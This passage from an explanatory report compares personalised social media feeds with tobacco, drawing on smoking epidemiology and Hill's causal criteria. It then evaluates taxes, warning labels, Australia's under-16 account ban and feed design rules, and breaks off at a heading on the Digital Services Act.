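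Doll and Hill checked whether biased interviews could have produced this result. The interviewers had questioned 209 people whom they wrongly believed to have lung cancer. These people's smoking habits matched those of the other patients without the disease, so the interviewers had not exaggerated the smoking of anyone they thought had it. Patients with other chest diseases did not report unusually heavy smoking either, so chest illness had probably not led people to overstate how much they smoked. Doll and Hill could not explain why the lung cancer patients were slightly less likely to say that they inhaled, but they still concluded that smoking was an important cause of the disease. In an American study published the same year, Wynder and Graham found that only 1.3% of 605 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 14.6% of other male patients of similar ages.

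Case-control studies depend on what sick people remember. Doll and Hill therefore turned to a cohort study. In November 1951, 34,439 male British doctors reported their habits, and researchers recorded their deaths for the next 50 years. Doll, Peto and colleagues (2005), in *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking*, give these death rates from lung cancer:

| Smoking habit | Deaths per 100,000 men a year | Compared with non-smokers |
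|---|---|---|
| Lifelong non-smokers | 16.9 | 1 |
| Former cigarette smokers | 68.8 | 4.1 times |
| 1 to 14 cigarettes a day | 130.6 | 7.7 times |
| 15 to 24 a day | 233.8 | 13.8 times |
| 25 or more a day | 415.2 | 24.6 times |

The full harm of smoking took decades to appear. According to *The effect of smoking on lung cancer*, a review of studies from several countries, smokers in one cohort had about eight times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers after 20 years and more than 14 times after 40.

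Sceptics had another objection. Perhaps some hidden trait made people both take up smoking and develop cancer. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, explains how the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered it in 1959. Suppose that a trait X multiplies the risk of cancer by r, that a share p₁ of smokers and a share p₀ of non-smokers have it, and that smoking does nothing. Then

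smokers' risk ÷ non-smokers' risk = (1 + p₁(r − 1)) / (1 + p₀(r − 1))

Suppose smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, and smokers get it more often only because more of them have some other trait that does. However much that trait raises the risk, it must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain a ninefold difference. If one in ten non-smokers had it, at least nine in ten smokers would have to have it too. Cornfield and colleagues put the risk for heavy smokers at 60 times that of non-smokers, so at most one non-smoker in 60 could have the trait, and nobody could suggest one that fit.

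Another critic, Joseph Berkson, had argued that the way people entered the cohort studies made non-smokers look healthier than they were. If so, the gap between smokers and non-smokers should have narrowed over time, but it widened.

In 1962 the US Surgeon General, the government's leading public health official, set up a committee of ten experts who had not taken a public position on tobacco. They reviewed more than 7,000 articles, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*, and reported that average smokers had nine to ten times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and heavy smokers at least 20 times. The share of Americans who believed that smoking causes cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968.

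### Hill's viewpoints applied to feeds

Hill (1965), in *The Environment and Disease*, listed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal: strength, consistency, specificity, time order, dose and response, plausibility, coherence, experiment and analogy. He wrote that none of them could prove a cause and none was indispensable. He meant them to help judge whether anything else explained the facts as well as causation did, or better.

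In *Applying The Bradford Hill Criteria To Social Media Use*, the Stanford University psychiatrist Anna Lembke works through the criteria. Most of the studies in her article concern time spent on social media, so the case against personalised feeds in particular is weaker than her case against social media.

Hill put the strength of the association first. Lembke's article cites a survey of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, in which girls who used social media for more than five hours a day were three times as likely to be depressed as girls who did not use it. Among boys, the heavy users were twice as likely to be depressed as the non-users. Cornfield's formula shows why these ratios are weaker evidence than a ratio of nine. Suppose 30% of the heavy-using boys and 5% of the non-users had an earlier problem, such as neglect at home, that made depression six times as likely. The heavy users' risk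 would then be 2.5 ÷ 1.25 = 2 times the non-users' risk, even if social media had no effect on depression.

Weak associations can still be causal, and Hill warned against dismissing them. Smokers' death rate from coronary heart disease was at most twice that of non-smokers. But heart disease is so common that it accounted for more of smokers' extra deaths than lung cancer did, by the 1964 committee's figures. Depression is common too, so a small increase in risk would affect many people, although a small increase would be harder to prove.

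Hill's evidence for consistency was 29 case-control studies and 7 cohort studies that linked smoking to lung cancer. Studies of social media agree less. Those of Facebook's arrival at colleges and the spread of fast internet suggest some harm, as do most trials of quitting social media, but the large Manchester study found no link and the Swedish study found none after adjustment.

Repeating the same kind of study would not settle this. Hill gave the example of researchers who ask patients about recent crises at home, and compare those having ulcer operations with those having hernia operations. A man whose wife has just left him may put off a hernia operation, but he must have a perforated ulcer treated at once. Every such study will therefore link crises to ulcers, whether or not crises cause ulcers. Surveys that question teenagers only once have a similar flaw, because unhappiness may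 lead teenagers to use social media more.

Smoking also had a specific effect. British doctors who smoked died of lung cancer far more often than non-smokers, but they did not die more often from a group of 13 cancers that earlier research had not clearly tied to smoking. Researchers have linked social media to depression, anxiety, poor sleep, attention problems, drug use and low grades, all of which have many other causes. Lembke accepts that specificity may not be possible for mental illness. Hill did not insist on it, and a single cause can produce several diseases, as milk did when it spread typhoid, diphtheria and tuberculosis.

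It was easy to establish that smoking came before lung cancer, because people start smoking decades before they develop the disease. Depression can come before or after heavy use of social media. Lembke's article cites a study in which heavier use predicted depression six months later among 990 young adults who were not depressed at the start, while depression at the start did not predict a rise in use. Results from the cohorts of younger people described earlier differ on which comes first.

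Lembke calls the evidence that harm rises with dose robust. She cites an analysis of 27 studies with 55,340 adolescents, which found that each extra hour of social media a day was associated with a 13% higher risk of depression. If that compounds, five hours a day is associated with 1.84 times the risk at none, whereas even the lightest smokers in the study of doctors had 7.7 times the non-smokers' death rate from lung cancer. The association is also weaker evidence of harm than it is for smoking, because teenagers who are already unhappy may spend more time on social media. These studies measured time on social media, not how closely each feed matched its user, so they can't show that more personalisation does more harm.

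Hill thought experiments could provide the strongest support for a causal claim. For smoking, the evidence came from people who chose to quit. Former smokers among the doctors died of lung cancer about a quarter as often as current smokers. Social media researchers have dozens of randomised trials, but the largest found only small gains from leaving a platform, and the few that removed personalisation and measured mental health found no gains. Felton's caution about short trials applies to cigarettes too, since a month without them would not have visibly reduced lung cancer.

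Hill noted that what seems plausible depends on the biological knowledge of the day. Lembke argues that social media acts on the brain's reward system, and cites a study in which activity in one part of that system predicted how much people used Facebook. But money and a good reputation activate the same system, so the study shows that social media is rewarding, not that it is harmful. Lost sleep and unfavourable comparison with others are more convincing mechanisms of harm.

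Coherence means that a causal claim fits the other known facts. In many countries, teenage depression rose as smartphones spread, which fits a causal link, but life satisfaction rose in South Korea, which does not fit well.

Hill also allowed arguments from analogy. He thought that once doctors knew thalidomide caused birth defects, they should accept weaker evidence against another drug taken in pregnancy. Gambling is the most useful analogy for feeds, because it shows that people can become addicted to a behaviour without taking a drug.

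By 1959 smoking explained the lung cancer figures better than any rival explanation did. For social media as a whole, the natural experiments make it more likely than not that some young people are harmed. Personalised ranking meets far fewer of Hill's conditions for inferring causation. Trials show that it holds attention, but the claim that it damages mental health still rests mainly on plausible mechanisms.

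### The case for the comparison

Most people who make the comparison do not claim that feeds are as deadly as cigarettes. *From tobacco to TikTok* (2026), an article in the medical journal BMJ, argues that the March verdicts against Meta and Google have given the comparison a structural basis as well as a rhetorical one. It predicts a wave of public health lawsuits that could be the largest since the American tobacco settlement of 1998.

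Platforms resemble cigarettes partly in their design. Nicotine keeps smokers smoking, and platforms use infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised ranking to keep people watching. Allcott and colleagues found evidence that self-control problems drive some social media use, which supports the comparison. Both industries also gain from customers who start young. If habits formed at 13 last, a platform that attracts a teenager may keep that user into adulthood.

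The comparison is persuasive largely because smoking does its harm slowly. Doll and Hill noted that lung cancer appeared 20 to 50 years after people began to smoke, so anyone who judged cigarettes after five years would have seen little of it. The longest study of teenagers described earlier lasted five years, so it could have missed harm that develops as slowly.

That argument justifies long-term research, but it could equally excuse a lack of evidence against any new product. It also fits awkwardly with the claims of advocates such as Haidt and Rausch, who blame social media for a rise in depression that began soon after teenagers got smartphones. If they are right, much of the harm appeared within a few years, and studies of that length should be able to find it.

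Meta's unpublished surveys and its halted Project Mercury are another parallel with tobacco. But outside researchers have published trials with similar results, so the public has not had to rely on leaks to learn about this kind of harm.

Cigarette companies also worked to keep the scientific question open. In 1954 manufacturers helped set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which paid for research and issued reports on smoking and health. Lembke recounts that the companies blamed cancer on asbestos, air pollution and an inborn tendency to the disease. One industry statement suggested that the statistics against smoking could also incriminate "any one of many other aspects of modern life". Cornfield and colleagues complained that doubts persisted partly because cigarettes supported a large industry "skilled in the arts of mass persuasion".

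Critics see the same tactic in the social media trials. According to After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media*, the companies told K.G.M.'s jury that there was no scientific evidence that their platforms harm adolescents' mental health. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has repeatedly called the academic evidence merely correlational. That description is out of date, because the research now includes randomised trials and natural experiments.

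But academics have raised similar doubts. Sewall and Parry (2024), in *Social media and youth mental health*, argue that people who call social media the main cause of a youth mental health crisis often rely on correlations and ignore family, social and psychological influences. Cornfield and colleagues could go through the objections about smoking one by one and show that each was unlikely to explain the evidence. Nobody can yet do the same for social media, so doubt about its effects is not in itself a sign of a campaign to create it.

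### The case against the comparison

*What many parents are missing about the social media verdict and addiction*, from Your Local Epidemiologist, points out that cigarettes have no safe dose, while the effects of social media are far more complicated. Tews adds that social media has real benefits, citing the 2024 National Academies report, which described how it connects friends and family and helps people learn about current events. These benefits are a strong objection to treating a whole platform like a cigarette, but a weaker defence of personalised ranking, since many of them would remain in a feed ordered by time.

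The most serious problem for the comparison is that the average effects are small. Haidt and Rausch reply that these effects are as large as others that society takes seriously. On After Babel, they compare the average benefit of 0.22 SD that they take from the review of reduction trials with estimates that childhood maltreatment raises depression by the equivalent of 0.22 SD and anxiety by 0.25 SD. But 0.22 SD is several times what the largest deactivation trials found. It also measures how volunteers felt after cutting down for a short time, whereas maltreatment can affect people for decades.

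Users also differ widely in how social media affects them. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* argues that social media is a problem for a small group of children, and that broad bans and lawsuits hurt the many others whom it helps. In their introduction to Lembke's article, Haidt and Rausch answer that close to 90% of lifelong smokers never develop lung cancer. This variation does not show that a product is safe. It still matters to regulators, because a measure that discourages all smokers does little harm to those who would have escaped cancer, while one that discourages all social media users could make it harder for some to stay in touch with friends.

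Tews also points out that cigarettes put a toxic substance into the body and social media does not. Gambling can do serious harm without one, but the difference still affects the evidence, because researchers could find carcinogens in smoke and test them on animals, whereas no such test exists for a feed.

Tews and Techdirt both object to calling heavy use an addiction. Anderson and Wood, who found that people overestimate their own addiction to Instagram, tested how the label affects users. Some users read a passage from a US Surgeon General's report that called excessive social media use addictive, then thought about their own use. Techdirt reports that they felt less in control, blamed themselves and the app more, and recalled more failed attempts to cut down than people who had not read it. Two minutes of reading may have no lasting effect, but campaigners who borrow the language of tobacco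 should take seriously the risk of causing these reactions.

The lack of an official diagnosis is a weaker objection, since the 1964 committee called smoking a habituation rather than an addiction, partly because scientists did not yet fully understand nicotine.

Feeds also carry speech. Tews notes that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects what platforms show and what users read, whereas cigarettes express nothing. The plaintiffs answer that they are suing over design. The First Amendment objection limits what American lawmakers can do about feeds, but it does not affect whether feeds are harmful.

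### Gambling, alcohol and food

Gambling is the closest model for compulsive use. It involves no toxic substance, most people who gamble do so without serious trouble, and psychiatrists accept that some become addicted. However, a gambler's losses appear on a bank statement, which makes the harm easier to measure than a teenager's lost sleep or low mood.

Alcohol is a better guide than tobacco to how harm varies with the amount used. Lembke expects that a little social media may be neutral or even good for people and that a lot is harmful. She cites a risk of death for heavy drinkers 1.15 times that of non-drinkers, which is closer to the ratios for social media than to those for smoking.

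In alcohol research, moderate drinkers seemed healthier than people who drank nothing, partly because the non-drinkers included people who had given up after becoming ill. Teenagers who are not on social media may likewise include some who left because it made them miserable, and their low mood would make light use look better in surveys than it is.

After Babel compares social media to food, asking whether obesity and diabetes would rise if 90% of the world's children were eating an addictive chocolate bar ten times a day within a few years of its launch. The example explains how a product can do great harm because so many people use it so often, and because it crowds out better things. But it assumes that the product is harmful, since ten chocolate bars a day are clearly bad for a child. Food is perhaps a better model for regulation than tobacco, because people need to communicate, just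 as they need to eat. Governments can't sensibly aim to end either, but they can regulate the most harmful products.

### Whether tobacco's methods require tobacco's harms

In 2026 Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, said she would rather have her children smoke than be on social media by themselves. She later explained that she had meant to draw attention to online risks. ASH's *Why comparing social media and tobacco misses the point* (2026) objects to this ranking because smoking kills nearly two thirds of long-term users. ASH, a British charity that campaigns against smoking, has an interest in keeping attention on tobacco, but the figures support its objection, because nothing in the research on feeds suggests harm on that scale.

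Feeds can be much less harmful than cigarettes and still need regulation. ASH thinks the useful lesson of tobacco is about how governments respond to powerful industries. It argues that smoking fell because governments acted over many years, not because companies changed voluntarily. The same lesson applies to any industry that profits from heavy use of its product, even if the product is only mildly harmful.

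Hill's lecture offers a way to decide how much evidence a measure needs. He thought scientists should judge causes without regard to the consequences, but that the evidence required for action should depend on the cost of being wrong. He gave three examples:

- Slight evidence could justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, because little harm would follow from a mistake.
- Fair evidence could justify replacing a workplace oil that probably causes cancer.
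- Only very strong evidence could justify making people give up cigarettes, or the fats and sugar they enjoy.

By this reasoning, turning off autoplay by default for children needs less evidence than closing every account held by someone under 16. Turning off autoplay inconveniences users little and a government can easily reverse it, while closing accounts also takes away contact with friends. But turning off autoplay will do little good if most of the damage comes from children comparing themselves with classmates.

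Born in Bradford's *From observation to intervention*, written by the team that surveyed pupils in that city, argues that the long-running debate over causes distracts from finding out what to do about screen time. Testing a policy can answer both questions, because if an age limit or a design rule improves teenagers' health, that is also evidence about the cause. Hill recognised this when he listed preventive action among the sources of experimental evidence.

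Tobacco regulation also depends on how people buy cigarettes. Governments can tax each packet, require a warning on it and forbid shops to sell it to children, but most feeds are free and have no packaging.

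## Taxes, warnings and age limits

Smoking fell in rich countries partly because governments made cigarettes more expensive, put warnings on the packets and stopped shops selling them to children. Lawmakers have tried a version of each measure on social media.

### Taxing something that is free

In rich countries, a 10% rise in the price of cigarettes cuts smoking by roughly 4%. If a new tax raised the price of a packet from $8 to $10, a 25% rise, smokers who used to buy a million packets would buy about 900,000. Their total spending would go up from $8 million to $9 million, and the tax would still bring in money. Young people tend to respond most to price rises because they have less to spend.

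Users give a free feed their time rather than money, so there is no price for a tax to raise. The *Digital Addiction* trial comes closest to showing what a price would do. It paid participants to cut down, so every hour they spent on the apps lost them money. Their use fell by more than a third, so people respond to a price on their time. But a government that charged users by the hour would have to meter everyone, and it would charge a teenager as much for messaging a friend as for watching strangers' videos.

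Maryland has taxed revenue from digital advertising since 2022, at rates from 2.5% to 10% that rise with a company's worldwide revenue. Companies have fought the tax in court. Chicago's 2026 budget introduced a charge on large social media companies of 50 cents a month for each user in the city.

Neither levy gives a company much reason to make its feed easier to leave. In the table below, which uses invented figures, a company can offer a calm feed or a more compelling one. The average user watches the calm feed for 30 hours a month, and it earns $8 from advertisers. The average user watches the more compelling feed for 50 hours, and it earns $10. Each feed costs $2 to run.

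| Levy | Monthly profit from the calm feed | Monthly profit from the compelling feed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6.00 | $8.00 |
| 10% of advertising income | $5.20 | $7.00 |
| 50 cents per user | $5.50 | $7.50 |
| 15 cents per hour of use | $1.50 | $0.50 |

The advertising tax takes the same share of income from both feeds, and the charge per user takes the same sum from each, so the compelling feed still earns more. A levy on time makes it earn less than the other feed once the rate passes 10 cents an hour, because its extra 20 hours bring in only $2. But the levy would also fall on hours that people value, and the company might respond by showing more advertisements per hour.

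A small advertising tax could still matter if keeping users online for longer costs a company nearly as much as it earns from the extra time, because the tax would make the effort unprofitable. A very high tax could make subscriptions more attractive than advertising, and a subscriber pays the same for one hour a month as for 50. At Maryland's rates, the tax mainly raises money. That may be worth doing, for instance to pay for treatment, but tobacco taxes are meant to reduce smoking.

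### Warnings on cigarettes

Congress first required health warnings on cigarettes in 1965, according to Popular Science's *Like cigarettes and alcohol, Surgeon General says social media needs warning labels*. Many countries have since added pictures, such as photographs of diseased lungs.

Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, put either text or picture warnings on the packets of 2,149 American smokers for four weeks. In the picture group 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% in the text group. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group had not smoked for at least a week, compared with 3.8% of the text group. The pictures therefore helped about two more smokers in every hundred to stop, at least for a while.

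Warnings change attitudes more easily than behaviour. Tech Policy Press reports that in a 2021 trial led from the University of California, San Diego, picture warnings lowered smokers' opinions of cigarettes but did not measurably reduce how many they smoked over three months. *Nonsmokers' responses to new warning labels on smokeless tobacco and electronic cigarettes* reports that non-smokers' ratings of the harm rose by 0.54 standard deviations (SD) after they saw e-cigarette advertisements with a picture warning. The existing text warning raised ratings by 0.24 SD, only slightly more than the 0.19 SD rise in a group that saw only a control advertisement.

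Warnings may also work less well inside a feed. *The Impact of Health Warnings in e-Cigarette Content on Instagram* reports that, in an experiment, adding health warnings to influencers' posts about e-cigarettes had no overall effect on people's attitudes, beliefs about the health risks or intention to vape. Posts claiming that e-cigarettes were relatively safe did weaken people's belief in the risks.

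### Warnings on social media

In June 2024 Vivek Murthy, then the US Surgeon General, called for a law requiring a warning label on social media platforms. He argued that labels had helped to reduce smoking (Fortune, 2024) and that a label would remind families that social media "has not been proved safe". Attorneys general from 42 states then petitioned Congress for a federal warning, according to Stanford's *Warning labels could curb young people's social media use* (2026).

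California, Colorado, Minnesota and New York have passed warning-label laws, and the industry is challenging all of them in court. California's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is the only one that specifies the wording of the warning. New York's, signed in December 2025, is aimed at platforms with infinite scroll, autoplay and algorithmic feeds. Techlicious gave Minnesota's start date as 1 July 2026, but OrthoAtlanta's more recent *Can Warning Labels On Social Media Protect Teenagers?* lists California's law as the first to take effect, so Minnesota's has probably been delayed.

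A federal bill, the Stop the Scroll Act, passed the Senate Commerce Committee on 14 April 2026. Users under 18 would see a pop-up warning each time they open an app and would have to acknowledge it before continuing. The Surgeon General would write the warning, and the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, would enforce the rule.

Researchers at Stanford showed 1,012 people aged 13 to 29 a set of social media warnings in random order, laid out as if on an Instagram page. The warnings covered addiction, body image, sleep, depression, anxiety and mental health in general. Participants rated how much each message discouraged them from using social media and how much it raised their awareness of harm. For comparison, they also rated a message about seatbelts and one that suggested taking a break, similar to a prompt on TikTok.

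All the warnings scored higher than the seatbelt message, as expected, since it was unrelated to social media. The suggestion to take a break is a harder comparison, and most of the health warnings scored higher than that too. Warnings about depression, anxiety and general mental health scored best, while the addiction warning did no better than the suggestion to take a break. Anderson and Wood also found that reading about social media addiction made Instagram users feel less in control, which gives lawmakers a second reason to leave the word "addiction" off a label.

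The study measured how people thought a warning would affect them, and people are poor judges of that. Participants were not using an app at the time, so the study could not show whether warnings change use. Anna Grummon, who led the study, said that researchers still need to find out how pop-ups affect behaviour. Under the Stop the Scroll Act, a teenager who opens TikTok eight times a day, the average for its users, would see the pop-up about 2,900 times a year and would probably soon learn to dismiss it without reading. Smokers also see the same packet many times a day, but they do not have to dismiss its warning to reach a cigarette.

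A warning should also be true. One message in the study stated that using social media "causes sleep problems", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports for most users. California's warning says that social media may benefit some young people, that it "is associated with significant mental health harms" and that nobody has proved it safe for them. This is closer to what researchers know, and participants rated it about as highly as the other health warnings, although it is longer and more complicated. Labels cost little, so on Hill's reasoning they need less evidence than a ban would. But teenagers who feel fine may learn to ignore official warnings, including warnings about things much more likely to hurt them.

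### Minimum ages for cigarettes and games

Fortune also quoted the psychologist Jean Twenge, who wanted lawmakers to raise the minimum age for social media from 13 to 16 and make companies check users' ages. At the time, the platforms relied on users to state their own age.

Raising the age of sale has worked for tobacco. England raised it from 16 to 18 in October 2007, and smoking among 16- and 17-year-olds fell from about 24% to 17%, a larger drop than among adults. Needham, Massachusetts, raised its age from 18 to 21 in 2005. Between 2006 and 2010, the share of its high school pupils who had smoked in the past month fell from 13% to 7%, while in neighbouring towns it fell from 15% to 12%. Needham's pupils could have driven to the next town for cigarettes, so the result suggests a limit can help even when it is easy to get around.

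Age limits on tobacco depend on shopkeepers seeing their customers, and on 15-year-olds having few 21-year-old friends who could buy it for them. But a child can open a social media account alone, at home and for free.

China's limits on online gaming are a closer precedent. In 2019 the government restricted minors to 90 minutes a day on most days and required games companies to check players' identities. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) examined more than seven billion hours of play on Chinese accounts. Heavy play did not become less common after the rules began. However, the data did not show who was a minor, so the much larger number of adults could have hidden a fall among children. Children may also have played on their parents' accounts. The data predate the much stricter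 limit of three hours a week that China set in 2021.

### Australia's minimum age of 16

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required certain platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, considers Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube to be covered. Children and parents face no penalty. Companies that systematically fail to comply can be fined up to A$49.5 million, and in June the government announced plans to double the maximum, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). In March eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube.

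Platforms closed or restricted accounts quickly. eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* covers only the first half of December, and the Australian Government put the total at 5 million by early March. The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) reports that Meta had removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts by the law's first anniversary.

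Those figures count accounts, and one child may have several, some of them long abandoned. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports a better guide, a survey of the same 803 children aged 10 to 15, and one parent of each, just before the law began and again about three months later.

| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on any restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
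| With a YouTube account | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| With a Snapchat account | 28.6% | 23.3% |
| With a TikTok account | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| With an Instagram account | 21.6% | 19.3%, could be chance |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who thought most others their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who thought those without it were missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
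| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Account ownership fell by about a fifth, but use fell much less. The law restricts only accounts, so a child can still watch videos on some platforms without logging in, or on a parent's phone. The true effect may be a little larger than the table shows, because children normally open more accounts as they get older and these children were three months older at the second survey.

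Most of the children who kept their accounts did not need a trick to do so. Half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said it had guessed their age wrongly. About 37% had listed their age as 16 or over. *What can we learn from Australia's social media ban for teens?* (Nowak, 2026) reports that in the weeks before the law began, teenagers swapped tips for fooling the age check, such as making a double chin. eSafety's compliance report, *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), found that some platforms invited children already registered as under 16 to take an age check and let them repeat it until they passed.

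### First findings on well-being and use

Children's sleep, self-esteem, distress and general well-being did not change between the two surveys. When asked directly, 65.4% of the children said the law had made no difference to them, 19.9% said it had had a negative effect and 11.5% said it had had a positive one. Beforehand, 43.8% had expected a negative effect.

This is very weak evidence about whether leaving social media helps. Suppose every child who lost all their accounts gained 0.2 SD in well-being, which is generous given the trials of quitting. The net share of children who lost all their accounts was only about one in ten, so the average across the whole sample would rise by 0.02 SD. If children's scores in the two surveys had a correlation of 0.6, the smallest change that a survey of 803 children could reliably detect using eSafety's strict test of significance would be about 0.11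 SD, more than five times that rise.

Fewer children now think that everyone is on social media or that those without it miss out, and the share of parents who feel pressure to allow what other parents allow fell from 22.6% to 17.3%. These beliefs matter because of the collective trap described earlier, in which people stay on an app because others do. If the shift continues, the law could become easier to enforce over time, since each friend who leaves gives the others less reason to stay. The shift could also fade, because months of news coverage may have changed these beliefs more than the account closures did.

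eSafety enforces the law that it is evaluating, although Stanford academics helped to design the study and reviewed the report. Independent researchers have reached a similar view of the early results. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 16 before the law and three months after it. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. Between 15% and 19% had used a fake account and 6% to 11% a private browser, and Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) adds that 9% to 29% had used someone else's account.

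To estimate the law's effect, Barnes and colleagues used a regression discontinuity, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. Someone aged 15 years and 11 months should be much like someone aged 16 years and one month, except that the law covers only the younger one, so a sudden jump in use at 16 would be due to the law. They found no clear jump in either the share who used social media every day or the hours of use.

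The study could have detected only a very large effect, although news coverage treated this result as a sign that the law was having little effect. The researchers chose their sample size by assuming that daily use would differ by 45 percentage points at the cut-off, for example 90% on one side and 45% on the other. The law is also likely to have the least effect on people close to 16. Software that estimates age from a selfie has most trouble with people near the limit, and a boy who is nearly 16 has many friends who are allowed accounts. Some of those just over 16 at the second survey had been under 16 when the law began, so they may have lost their accounts and only recently got them back.

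A rougher comparison in the same data suggests the opposite. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15 and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. If daily use would otherwise have risen as much in the younger group as in the older one, the law cut it by 18 points. That assumption is doubtful, the groups are small and daily use did not change among 12- and 13-year-olds, so neither result supports a firm conclusion. Both surveys found that the law has so far removed only a minority of children from the platforms.

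The Australian government defends the law by comparing it to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is fair in one respect, since governments don't abolish a drinking age because some 15-year-olds drink. But few people would support a drinking age if more than four in five children still drank.

### What an age limit costs

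**Lost support.** Jeff Hancock, the Stanford psychologist whose laboratory is helping eSafety, told Nowak that teenagers felt they were losing ways to reach their dance teams, small businesses and grandparents. One child in eSafety's survey used Snapchat to swap shifts at work. According to Briefly's *Three months into Australia's world-first social media ban for under-16s*, an adviser at Headspace, a youth mental health organisation, said that about one in ten teenagers coming to its centres cited the ban as a reason for seeking help. She added that the data were still minimal, and the figure does not show how many would have come anyway.

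The loss probably falls hardest on teenagers who have few friends nearby, such as some gay or disabled teenagers and those in remote places. Serious harm to them could occur with little change in the average. eSafety's first sample was too small to analyse these groups separately, but eSafety plans to do so if later surveys include enough of them.

**Privacy.** A shopkeeper can check a customer's age by looking at a face or a card without keeping a record, but a platform has to check millions of people it can't see. Adults must prove their age too for the check to work. Selfies and identity documents are sensitive records that a company could misuse or lose to hackers. Australian law lets platforms choose any method that is effective and protects privacy, but these aims conflict. Age estimates from a face are imprecise, so a platform that wants to catch nearly every 15-year-old must also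 stop many 17-year-olds and ask them for documents.

**Moves to other services.** The children in eSafety's survey used messaging apps and online games more often after the law began. The share using Pinterest rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and the share using Reddit, which the law is supposed to restrict, rose from 6.1% to 9.4%. Some of these moves may be good for them. Van der Wal and colleagues found no harm from WhatsApp, and the children who switched to messaging were mostly girls, the group researchers worry about most. But smaller services may have fewer moderators.

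Hidden use is a greater worry. A third of parents did not know that their child had been on social media, up from under a quarter, and the increase occurred only among parents of girls and of children aged 10 to 12. Children may be hiding their use, or parents may assume that the law has solved the problem. Either way, a girl who receives a threatening message may be less likely to tell anyone. A child who poses as an adult also loses whatever protections the platform gives to teenage accounts.

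One possible advantage of watching without an account is a less personalised feed. An Australian 13-year-old who watches YouTube logged out may get one, like the logged-out users in the Douyin trials, though a platform can still learn from what someone does in one sitting. A child who borrows a parent's account gets a feed tailored to the parent, which may be worse.

### Countries that have followed

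Other governments are pursuing age limits without waiting for Australia's results. In June 2026 the British government announced plans to stop platforms offering services to under-16s, and its technology minister promised to require "highly effective" age checks instead of reasonable steps, according to GMX. France's National Assembly has passed a bill that sets the age at 15 and includes some provision for parental consent. Barnes and colleagues list Slovenia, Poland, Spain, Denmark and Malaysia as considering limits, and Xinhua adds Greece, Norway and Türkiye.

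If stricter checks work, Britain could show what happens when most children actually leave social media, which Australia has not yet done. Cotton and Gleeson doubt that this would reduce anxiety and depression much, because both are only weakly linked to time on social media. *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) reports on Australian research suggesting that the age at which children start may matter as much as restricting access.

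Comparisons between countries will be hard to interpret, because governments choose when to act and change other things at the same time. Felton recommends trials that randomise whole groups, and a government could run one cheaply by introducing an age limit region by region in random order. Australia cannot do this because its law took effect everywhere on the same day. Its evaluation will survey children until late 2027, when those who were 10 at the start will be only 12, so the planned surveys will end before any benefit from spending all of early adolescence without an account can appear.

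## Rules on the design of feeds

An age limit keeps some people off a platform but doesn't change it for everyone else. Tobacco regulators can also set product standards, which control what cigarettes may contain, whoever buys them. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed capping nicotine at 0.7 milligrams per gram of tobacco. American cigarettes average about 17 milligrams per gram, so the cap would cut their nicotine content by around 96%.

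Smoke causes most of the disease, but nicotine keeps people smoking. The FDA expected that if cigarettes contained less nicotine, many smokers would quit and many young people would never become addicted. One worry was that smokers would smoke more to make up for the lost nicotine. In a six-week trial of 840 smokers, which Donny, Denlinger and colleagues published in 2015, people who received cigarettes with 2.4 milligrams of nicotine or less smoked 15 to 17 cigarettes a day, compared with 21 or 22 for those with the usual amount.

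The FDA made its proposal in the last days of the Biden administration and had not finalised it by the end of 2025. Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice (2026) report in *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* that the agency has since loosened its regulation of new vapes and nicotine pouches. That could make a cap work better, because smokers would have more products to switch to, but it also suggests that the agency has little interest in strict new limits.

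### The equivalent of nicotine in a feed

In a feed, the equivalent of nicotine would be whatever keeps people scrolling after they would rather stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness in the model described earlier. Nobody can measure it directly, as a laboratory can measure nicotine, and some of what makes a feed hard to leave is also what people like about it. Regulators therefore have to restrict something they can observe, such as endless scrolling, the use of personal data or the signals that the ranking rewards.

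The last kind of rule could reverse the ranking of the two videos in the earlier example. The video of icy roads outranked the one of the friend's concert when the platform gave watching a weight of 2. If a regulator banned the use of viewing time, the concert would score 0.70 and the icy roads 0.15.

The benefit of such a rule is less certain than that of a nicotine cap, because people who smoke less inhale less of something that kills. Scrolling less frees some time, but in the largest trials even leaving a platform altogether did little for the average adult's mental health. A rule that only shortens visits would probably do less.

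### What the Digital Services Act requires

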